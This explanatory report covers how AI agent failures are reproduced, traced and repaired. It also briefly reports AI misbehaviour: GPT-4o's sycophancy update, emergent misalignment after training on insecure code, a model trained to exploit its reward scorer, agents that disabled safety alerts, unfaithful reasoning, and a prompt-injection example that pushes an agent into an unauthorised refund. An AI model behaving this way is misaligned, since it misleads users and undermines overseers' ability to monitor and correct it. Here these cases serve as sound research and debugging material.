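Bugs are usually much easier to fix when a programmer can reproduce them. Reproducing a language model's failure is difficult because servers normally choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. Developers can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the server always choose the most likely token. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers.

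*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1 but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number. A model does billions of additions for each token.

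Thinking Machines found that the order of additions varies mainly because a server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The answer one person gets therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one is more likely, and every later token can then change too. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable times, but a server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice gets exactly the same results.

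In Thinking Machines' experiment, a large open model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". The company then rewrote the arithmetic so that it always added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical.

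Repeatable output is possible, but slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard version took 26 seconds and the repeatable one took 42, although Thinking Machines hadn't tried very hard to optimise it. But a company that rents its model can't make this change itself. If the invoice company reruns the credit note when the supplier's servers are quiet, the agent may get it right.

Agents' failures are even harder to reproduce, because one different word early on can send an agent to a different web page. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures from three systems in which several agents work together on web tasks, then reran each task three times at temperature 0. A rerun reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, and all three reruns reproduced it in only 41% of cases. Most of the runs that didn't repeat the original failure must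 have failed in some other way, because none of the methods that restarted the whole task, with or without feedback, fixed more than 6.9% of the failures in three attempts.

Recording a model's runs makes its failures easier to reproduce. Luan and colleagues built a tool that logs every model answer and tool result, then replays them up to a chosen point, which raised the reproduction rate to 81%. When a fault wasn't recorded, an investigator can only keep rerunning the task until it recurs. If the invoice agent misreads a certain credit note in 5% of runs, the investigator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. After changing something, the investigator would need another 59 runs without the error to be reasonably sure the change had made any difference.

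### Declining quality in Claude Code

Anthropic had trouble reproducing faults again in spring 2026, when users of its coding agent, Claude Code, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* eventually traced the complaints to three changes:

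- **4 March:** Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because some users waited so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- **26 March:** Anthropic made a change that should have deleted Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program then deleted the reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude carried on working but lost track of why it had done things, and began to repeat itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
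- **16 April:** A new instruction told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions, and no more than 100 in its final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Users noticed the decline first. Anthropic started looking into their reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The reasoning bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments also happened to hide it from the engineers looking for it, who took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

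Again, all three causes were outside the model. The reasoning bug was an ordinary coding mistake, and newer models may help find such mistakes faster. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the other code needed for context, the model found the bug, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

The instruction about length is harder to explain. It contains no mistake, and a programmer couldn't tell from reading it that it would make Claude worse at coding. Several weeks of testing hadn't shown any harm either. Anthropic discovered the effect by removing lines from Claude's instructions to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company therefore has good evidence that the line did harm, at least in combination with other changes to the instructions, but its account doesn't explain why a limit on words would lead to worse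 code. The explanation, if there is one, is in the model, even though the faulty instruction was in the harness.

### Which step went wrong?

When an agent fails after fifty steps, someone has to find the step that caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for this task with 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and it counts the earliest such error as the cause.

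Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models and asked which agent had made the decisive error, and at which step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step.

Results have improved a lot since then. In June 2026 *FALAT* (2026) introduced a method that found the right step in 46.0% of the shorter logs and 29.1% of the longer ones. In October Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, reported that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic could do about as well without any special method. They found 43% to 52% of the errors in short logs, which averaged nine steps, and 25% to 39% in long ones, which averaged 29. (With only about 28 long logs, the second range is the difference between seven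 right answers and eleven.)

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on the benchmark as a whole. Its method first works out which steps used information from which earlier steps, then follows suspicious steps backwards to their sources and forwards to their effects. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, but another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* at step 16. The mistake became visible only when the wrong count came out at step 19, but following the information back leads to step 16.

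Deng and colleagues also tested their method on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators inserted the errors deliberately. The table compares their method with showing a model the whole log, using GLM-5.2 for both.

| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Pro, exact step | Pro, within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
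| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

Even the simple method gets 69.7% on the newer benchmark, so most of the apparent progress from 17.9% to 80.3% comes from changing the test. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and they have a known location, which natural errors often lack. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the original cases in *DoVer* and thought the official answer was uncertain in 14. In seven of those, they couldn't find a clear error at the step the experts had named. GPT-5 scored 53% on the clear cases and 7% on the uncertain ones. Scores on Who&When are therefore low partly because models are bad at finding the step that caused the failure, and partly because such a step doesn't always exist.

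The results for answers within three steps are more encouraging, because a model that gets a developer to roughly the right place about 70% of the time saves a lot of reading, provided the developer still checks its answers.

### Asking the model

Finding the step where an agent went wrong doesn't explain why it went wrong. If the log shows that the invoice agent misclassified a document, the company still wants to know why the agent mistook a credit note for an invoice. The easiest thing to do is ask the agent. It might reply that the heading was missing, and today's reasoning models will often have written a similar explanation before they acted.

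A model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation needn't match the computation that produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal features of Claude Haiku 3.5 as it added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the one.

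In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a complete account of its reasoning ought to mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

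Those models are old now, and a model can use a hint without writing anything down. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued later in 2025 that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. Anthropic's Claude Code bug supports this. Deleting the old reasoning made Claude forgetful and repetitive, so the model must have been relying on what it had written, at least for long coding tasks.

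Investigators should probably treat an agent's stated reason for a failure as a lead to test. It is easy to collect and may well be right, but it may also be a guess. If the stated reason is a missing heading, the company can restore the heading and run the document again, which gives better evidence than the explanation alone.

### Goblins

Some failures come from the model's training, and in those cases the log may not show the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented example, in which the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

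In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI first saw clearly that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" more often. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check, and they found that it had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. No evaluation had flagged the increase, and it didn't look alarming, so OpenAI didn't pursue it further at the time.

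A few months later, users and staff noticed many more mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found the first real clue. The "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

OpenAI then looked at how it had trained that personality. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring system rewards some more than others, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The score meant to encourage a nerdy style was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

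That didn't explain why goblins turned up when nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. When OpenAI tracked the habit over the course of training, it found that mentions rose by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The company thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's own answers as examples in later training. It found many mentions of goblins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

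The first real clue to why the model kept mentioning goblins came roughly four months after the first measurement, even though anyone could find the habit by searching for the word. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI knew the cause, so it had the same habit. A tendency to pay credit notes when the label is in small type would be much harder to search for, and fewer people would report it because it is less amusing.

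### Tracing an answer to its training data

OpenAI could compare rewards because it had a particular word to look for. A more general method from statistics, the influence function, estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

The idea is to calculate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. Let θ be the model's weights, L(z, θ) its error on a training example z, and f(θ) the quantity to explain, such as the probability of calling this credit note an invoice. The influence of z on f is approximately

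−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The first term gives the direction of weight change that makes the wrong answer more likely. The last term, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which the example moves the weights. H describes how sharply the total training error curves as the weights change, and corrects for some weights moving more easily than others. If the example moves the weights towards the wrong answer, its influence is positive.

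Grosse and colleagues found that many training examples usually influenced an answer, which fits Kane's argument that there is rarely one bad document to remove. For larger models, the most influential examples tended to share an idea with the answer, while for small models they often shared only words. These findings are interesting to anyone who wants to understand models in general, but they are less useful to a company looking for something to fix, because a list of ten thousand slightly relevant documents does little to explain a failure.

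The calculation is also an approximation. The only sure way to check it is to retrain the model without the suspect examples, which hardly anyone can afford to do for a large model. The invoice company couldn't do it at all, because it has neither the weights nor the training data.

### Looking inside the network

If researchers could read a model's internal workings directly, they wouldn't need to rely on its self-reports. Two results from autumn 2026 about individual neurons make this look more feasible than it did a year ago. Cammarata hypothesizes that researchers can now understand most neurons, and Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

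For the misread credit note, an investigator with access to the weights would look for neurons that respond to credit notes and check whether they were active when the model read this one. If they were inactive, the model didn't recognise the document, and the investigator would next examine how it read the page. If they were active, the model recognised the document and the error came later. The investigator could then force those neurons on or off to see whether the answer changed.

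In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence for a cause of one common failure, inventing facts about people. In Claude Haiku 3.5, they found features that make the model decline to answer by default, and others that respond to familiar names and suppress that refusal. To test this explanation, they asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about, and it answered that it didn't know who he was. When they artificially activated the features for familiar names, it answered that he played chess. This suggests that a model sometimes invents facts when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has little other information about the person.

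They also acknowledged that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a person needed hours to understand how the model handled even a short one. An invoice agent's prompt may be thousands of words long, and Shone and Dunlap found that one wrong fact can involve many neurons.

An easier way to use a model's internals is to train a simple classifier on them without trying to understand them. Zheng and colleagues tested this with seven small open models on the Who&When logs. One 7-billion-weight model, when asked directly, identified the decisive error in at most 14% of the short logs. A classifier that read the same model's internal activity identified it in 48%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model's internal activity contains the answer even when its response doesn't. That may be right, but the classifier was trained on labelled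 examples from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned what errors in those logs usually look like. Either way, it points to the step without explaining the error.

### A good story and a tested cause

Models can already write convincing diagnoses of failures, but they are much worse at locating the original error. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose 270 failures by agents that operate computers or robots by looking at images. In one, an agent working out an expense claim misread a grade B as an A at step 26, so it applied a full allowance instead of 80% at step 75 and entered too large an amount at step 83. The best set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for searching the record, scored 76 out of 100 for backing up its diagnoses with evidence but only 39 for locating the original error. When it explained how an error had led to the failure, the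 record generally supported the links it described (85 out of 100), but the explanations included few of the events that human annotators had identified (15) and almost none of the connections between them (3).

A diagnosis can cite real evidence and be coherent but still be wrong about where the failure started. People also produce such diagnoses, and a tired engineer may accept one because it is easier to read than the log.

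An investigator can test a suspected cause by changing it and seeing what happens. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the earlier decision, so it is the wrong step to blame. To test whether the decision was the cause, an investigator can replace it, let the agent continue from there, and check whether it still issues the refund.

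Ma and colleagues automated this kind of test. Their system guesses which step went wrong, edits the instructions or plan at that point, and runs the agent again from there. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of its guesses, depending on how hard the tasks were, and left the rest unresolved. A failed edit refutes a guess only if the agent carried out the edit, and agents don't always follow instructions. Ma and colleagues also found that the same failed run could often be fixed by any one of several edits. If either a clearer scan or a better instruction would have stopped the bad payment, there is little point in arguing about which was the true cause, and the company may as well choose the cheaper fix.

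One successful rerun proves very little, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. Luan and colleagues make this point about repair methods that start the whole task again. A better measure is the difference

P(success | replay with the edit) − P(success | replay without the edit).

Suppose the invoice company replays the bad payment 20 times from just before the suspected step, with the correction, and the agent gets it right 16 times. If the agent also gets it right in 14 of 20 replays without the correction, the step probably had little to do with the failure. If it gets it right in only two of them, the step probably contributed to the failure.

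By this standard, the company investigations differ considerably. Anthropic compared results with and without the instruction about length, which is a real test even though nobody has explained the mechanism. It confirmed the token bug on Haiku 3.5, but its view that the same bug may have affected Sonnet 4 is a reasonable guess. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins is very probably right, but the evidence is circumstantial. The word became rarer when the company retired the Nerdy personality, which shows only that the Nerdy setting produced goblins. To show that the reward created the habit and that it spread from there, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in that reward, and it doesn't report having done so.

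### Planting faults on purpose

Published investigations can't show how often companies find the cause of a failure, because companies mostly write about the cases they solved. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why some of its agents had disabled safety alerts, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026).

A fairer test would be to hide a known cause and see whether people can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was odd about it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. One model and four teams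 isn't much evidence, but the invoice company has the same access as the fourth team.

An independent group could repeat this every year with many more faults. It might hide some in the harness, such as a step that drops the last page of a scan, and others in the training, such as a reward that slightly favours quick approvals. Retraining a large model from scratch would cost too much, so the training faults would have to go into the last stage. Some cases should contain no fault, to catch investigators who report one whether or not it exists. The investigators would have to name the cause and predict how the agent will behave on new documents once the organisers remove the fault. The organisers could check the prediction against a copy of the system without the fault.

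Thirty faults of each kind would be enough to tell a success rate of 80% from one of 40%. If investigators found most harness faults within a day but hardly any training faults, companies could expect to debug their agents but not the models inside them. If investigators found more training faults each year, and in less time, models would be becoming debuggable. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, as they seem to be in Who&When Pro, so AI companies would also need to publish how long each real investigation took, including the ones they gave up on.

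## Can a known failure be fixed without causing new ones?

Suppose the illustrative company has found that its invoice agent sometimes pays credit notes because the model overlooks the label when it is in small type at the foot of the page. In ordinary software, finding the cause would be most of the work. With a model, the company still has to choose a repair, and any change to how the agent reads credit notes may also change how it reads other documents. A case that worked before a change and fails after it is called a regression.

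| Repair | What it changes | What it can disturb |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction in the prompt | Text the model reads with every request | Requests that have nothing to do with the fault |
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Which cases reach the model or take effect | Legitimate cases that resemble the bad ones |
| Further training on corrected examples | Many weights, slightly | Behaviour the examples don't cover |
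| Direct editing | Selected weights, to replace particular facts | Other abilities, especially after many edits |
| Retraining | All the weights | Any answer the old version got right |
| Rollback | The whole version | Every improvement made since |

A company that rents its model can write instructions and filters, and some suppliers let it pay for further training. It can return to an older version only while the supplier still offers it.

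Giving the model an instruction is the easiest repair. OpenAI used one as a stopgap against GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins. It suppressed the habit in Codex but left it in the weights. Instructions can also cause new problems. Anthropic's word limit, for example, made Claude worse at coding. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to apply instructions written for one model only to that model.

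A filter doesn't change the model, so its side effects are easier to predict. The invoice company could have an ordinary program search each page for the words "credit note" and send any match to a clerk. That would also stop a genuine invoice that says "less credit note 417". OpenAI had the same problem when it searched its training data for creature words, because most uses of "frog" were legitimate. But a clerk at the invoice company would need only two minutes to deal with a false match. A filter is probably the best repair for a fault that a simple rule can recognise, but many faults can't be recognised that way.

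### Changing anything changes everything

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google explained why repairing one part of a model can affect the rest. They called the principle CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so the weight it gives to one depends on the others. For example, a simple model might estimate the risk of fraud from the size of an invoice and how long the company has known the supplier. If engineers add a third input, whether the supplier's bank account has changed, training will also adjust the weights on the first two. The model may then judge an invoice differently even when the bank account hasn't changed. The principle also applies to the choice of training data and training settings.

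A fix can also cause failures outside the model. Sculley and colleagues warn that even an improvement can do damage if another part of the system has adapted to the old fault. Suppose the old invoice model's estimates of its risk of error were three times too high, so the company sent invoices to a clerk when the estimate passed 9%, which meant a true risk of 3%. A new version's estimates are accurate. If nobody changes the threshold, the agent will now pay invoices with a true risk of up to 9%. Each of those invoices has an expected cost of up to €45, when a clerk could have decided it for €15. Other teams may also be using the model's output without having told anyone, perhaps to forecast cash, so nobody will know to warn them about the update.

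Sculley and colleagues were writing about models that companies trained on their own data for one purpose. A language model uses the same weights to read invoices, write emails and fix code, so a change to those weights can disrupt more tasks. Still, the slogan exaggerates, because most changes leave most answers as they were. It is more useful to ask how many answers a change breaks.

### Fifty repaired, thirty broken

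Suppose the illustrative company tests two versions of its agent on the same 10,000 invoices. The old version gets 100 wrong and the new one 80. The new version has repaired 50 of the old errors and broken 30 invoices that the old version handled correctly:

100 − 50 + 30 = 80.

Someone who sees only the two totals can't tell how many invoices the update broke. The number could be anywhere from zero to 80. The 30 new errors may also do more harm than the 50 the update fixed, because the clerks know where the old version goes wrong but have no reason to double-check a supplier whose bills have always been processed correctly.

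Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon (2020) studied this problem in image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They used the term "negative flips" for cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They trained two copies of the same network on the same photographs from different random starting points. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were for the worse, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the test images with no gain in overall accuracy. Retraining can therefore cause new errors even when nobody is trying to change anything.

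Their remedy was to penalise the new network during training for departing from the old one's output, with extra weight on the examples the old one had got right. With a smaller network, this cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging several networks cut negative flips to 1.70%, but took about 16 times as many weights. Only the organisation that trains a model can use these methods, so the invoice company would depend on its supplier to use them.

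Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, counted regressions between real versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. Each model graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the prompt stayed the same. Between Gemini 3.1 and 3.5 Flash Lite, accuracy rose by three to seven percentage points, but 5.7% of judgments went from right to wrong. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini the figure was 28.0%, and accuracy fell by more than 20 points. (The paper describes these figures as shares of the older model's correct judgments, but the larger ones fit its accuracy results only as shares of all judgments.)

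Accuracy rose between the same two GPT versions when a different prompt made the models first answer a list of questions about each passage, but 11.5% of judgments still broke. An update can therefore improve results for one customer and make them much worse for another who does the same job with a different prompt. Small updates were safer. The update from Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash broke only 2.3% of judgments with the first prompt.

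These rates may overstate how many judgments would break in a task like classifying invoices. A passage that moves from grade 2 to grade 3 counts as broken, though another human grader might have agreed with the move. Some reversals may also be due to chance. Yu and colleagues repeated part of the Gemini test three times and found that the averages hardly changed, but individual judgments could still have changed from run to run.

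If a company could predict which answers an update would break, it could send just those cases to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a warning sign in updates to small open models but found none that worked everywhere. In one example of a broken answer, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The new model's low confidence was the best sign on multiple-choice questions. On harder maths and on programming, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave the new answer often helped.

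Sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model gave a clear net gain in only one of three trials, because the old model got some of them wrong when the new one would have got them right. That gain was 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The company could try to fix the credit note errors by training the model on a few thousand correctly labelled credit notes, but training on a narrow task can change behaviour far outside it. The best-known evidence comes from training on bad examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, with answers that contained security holes and no warning about them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about wanting to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent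 misalignment.

The rate depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is fairer, and it is still a strange result from training on code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. Most of their bad examples were artificial, though. With data written by people, they found broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent.

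Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both among the largest. It usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. A company that tunes a rented model may not be able to choose when training stops, but training GPT-4o more gently removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

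This doesn't mean that training on correctly labelled credit notes would produce a malicious agent. Betley's team trained another copy on secure code and didn't see the effect. But training can cause problems without making an agent malicious. For example, an agent trained on thousands of credit notes may start to mistake other documents for them.

Training can also appear to remove a fault that is still there. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment on their tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a model trained on insecure code up to 10,000 good examples, after which at most about 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked for answers as Python code, which resembled the original bad data, the rate was 0.41%.

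That is low, and the extra training clearly helped. Mixing good and bad examples from the start worked much worse. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt resembled code. In another experiment, only the fish recipes in the training data contained poison. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

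A developer who tested only the standard questions would have approved all these models. The invoice company should therefore test a fix both on a general sample and on documents like the ones that caused the trouble, such as others with important words in small type.

### Editing facts one by one

Direct editing seems more precise. It changes selected weights to make the model give a new answer about one fact, such as who runs a company. Developers usually check that the model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is reworded, and answers unrelated questions as it did before.

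Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, found damage that those checks miss. After 1,000 edits with the mildest method tested, a light form of further training, a small Qwen model's score on a general exam was unchanged to four decimal places. But its accuracy on facts that nobody had edited fell from 59.2% to 47.1% when it had to answer using retrieved documents, some of them outdated or misleading. The test was deliberately hard, since every question came with conflicting documents. In three of the five combinations of model and method, 1,000 edits reduced the exam score to the level of guessing, even though every edited fact had changed as intended.

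Results depend heavily on the number of edits. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that one method, AlphaEdit, kept most of a model's general abilities after 100 medical edits, while an older method drove two test scores to zero. But AlphaEdit was among the methods that failed at 1,000 edits in Anand's experiment. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that substantially preserves general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits, which would be a big improvement, but Anand's mildest method also preserved the exam score. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the performance of every method it tested declined in the long run.

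Editing a model's weights may be reasonable for a handful of facts, but it is a poor way to maintain a model for years. It also suits facts better than skills. Reading small type is a skill, so when the model misreads it, there is no false fact to find and replace. When a supplier changes its name, the invoice company can update a database instead of the model's weights.

### The update that flattered its users

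Suppliers often combine many changes in one release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

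The update passed its offline tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares the results with those of the old one, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

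Expert testers talked to the model at length before release, and a few said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good numbers over the testers' impressions.

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both the training and the test. An invoice checker has the same problem if it misreads the same scans as the agent.

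By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

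The rollback worked well as a fallback because the old version was available and OpenAI could restore it without first understanding the fault. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

### When there is no way back

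OpenAI could withdraw the model but not the advice the model had already given. The problem is worse when an agent acts on its own. If the new invoice agent mishandles 30 payments a day and the company notices after ten days, going back to the old version stops new mistakes but doesn't undo the 300 already made. Holding each payment until the next morning helps only if someone finds the mistake overnight.

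The most expensive example comes from ordinary software. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes. Sculley and colleagues cite the case as a warning about leaving obsolete code in a working system. A technician had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and on the eighth, a new type of order activated an old, defective function. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's engineers then removed the new software from the other seven, which made the problem worse because those servers still had the old function too.

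Rolling back a model can cause new failures, because the rest of the system may have adapted to the new version. If the invoice company has lowered its handover threshold to suit the new model, it has to raise the threshold again when it restores the old one. It also loses whatever the new model did better. In Yu and colleagues' test, the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 broke 6.7% of judgments, but going back would have broken 21.8%.

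A company may also be unable to return to the old version, because suppliers retire old models and a customer can't run one whose weights it never had. With an open model, the company can keep a copy indefinitely, but it has to maintain the computers and software that run it. A company that plans to rely on rollback should therefore find out how long the old version will remain available, and have another fallback for after that.

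### Regression suites and staged release

Many engineers would say that software teams already know how to handle regressions. They run a large set of test cases after every change and release the new version to a few users first. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for language models. The team keeps a fixed set of cases covering the main tasks and past failures, and runs it whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes. The wording of an answer may differ, as long as the change doesn't introduce a factual error or leak private data.

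A model's answers vary, so a single failed case may be due to chance, while an average over all cases can hide a group that got much worse. *CASPER* (2026) therefore compares groups of similar cases, such as all credit notes from one supplier. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes another approach, in which testers check whether answers relate to each other as they should. For example, changing the date on a credit note shouldn't make the model classify it as an invoice.

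OpenAI builds a test suite from real traffic. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write its own, then looks for new kinds of bad behaviour and estimates how common they will be after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that for GPT-5.4, when the rate of some bad behaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). At the invoice company's volume, that rate would be about one payment every 20 days.

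An easier option is for the company to run both versions on the same 10,000 invoices, let only the old one make payments, and have the clerks check every invoice where the results differ. This finds every regression, because the old version was right and the new one is wrong, so their results must differ. In the example, the versions disagree on the 50 repaired invoices, the 30 broken ones, and at most the 50 that both got wrong. The clerks can find all 30 regressions by checking at most 130 invoices, which takes less than four and a half hours. The method works much less well for emails or long plans, where two good answers seldom match.

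Releasing the new version gradually limits the damage from faults the tests missed, but finding those faults takes time. If the company gives the new agent 1% of its invoices, or 100 a day, and 30 in 10,000 are regressions, it takes about ten days to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one, and somebody still has to notice it. A ten-day trial also won't reveal a fault that appears only at the end of the year, and a forger can wait until the new version handles every invoice.

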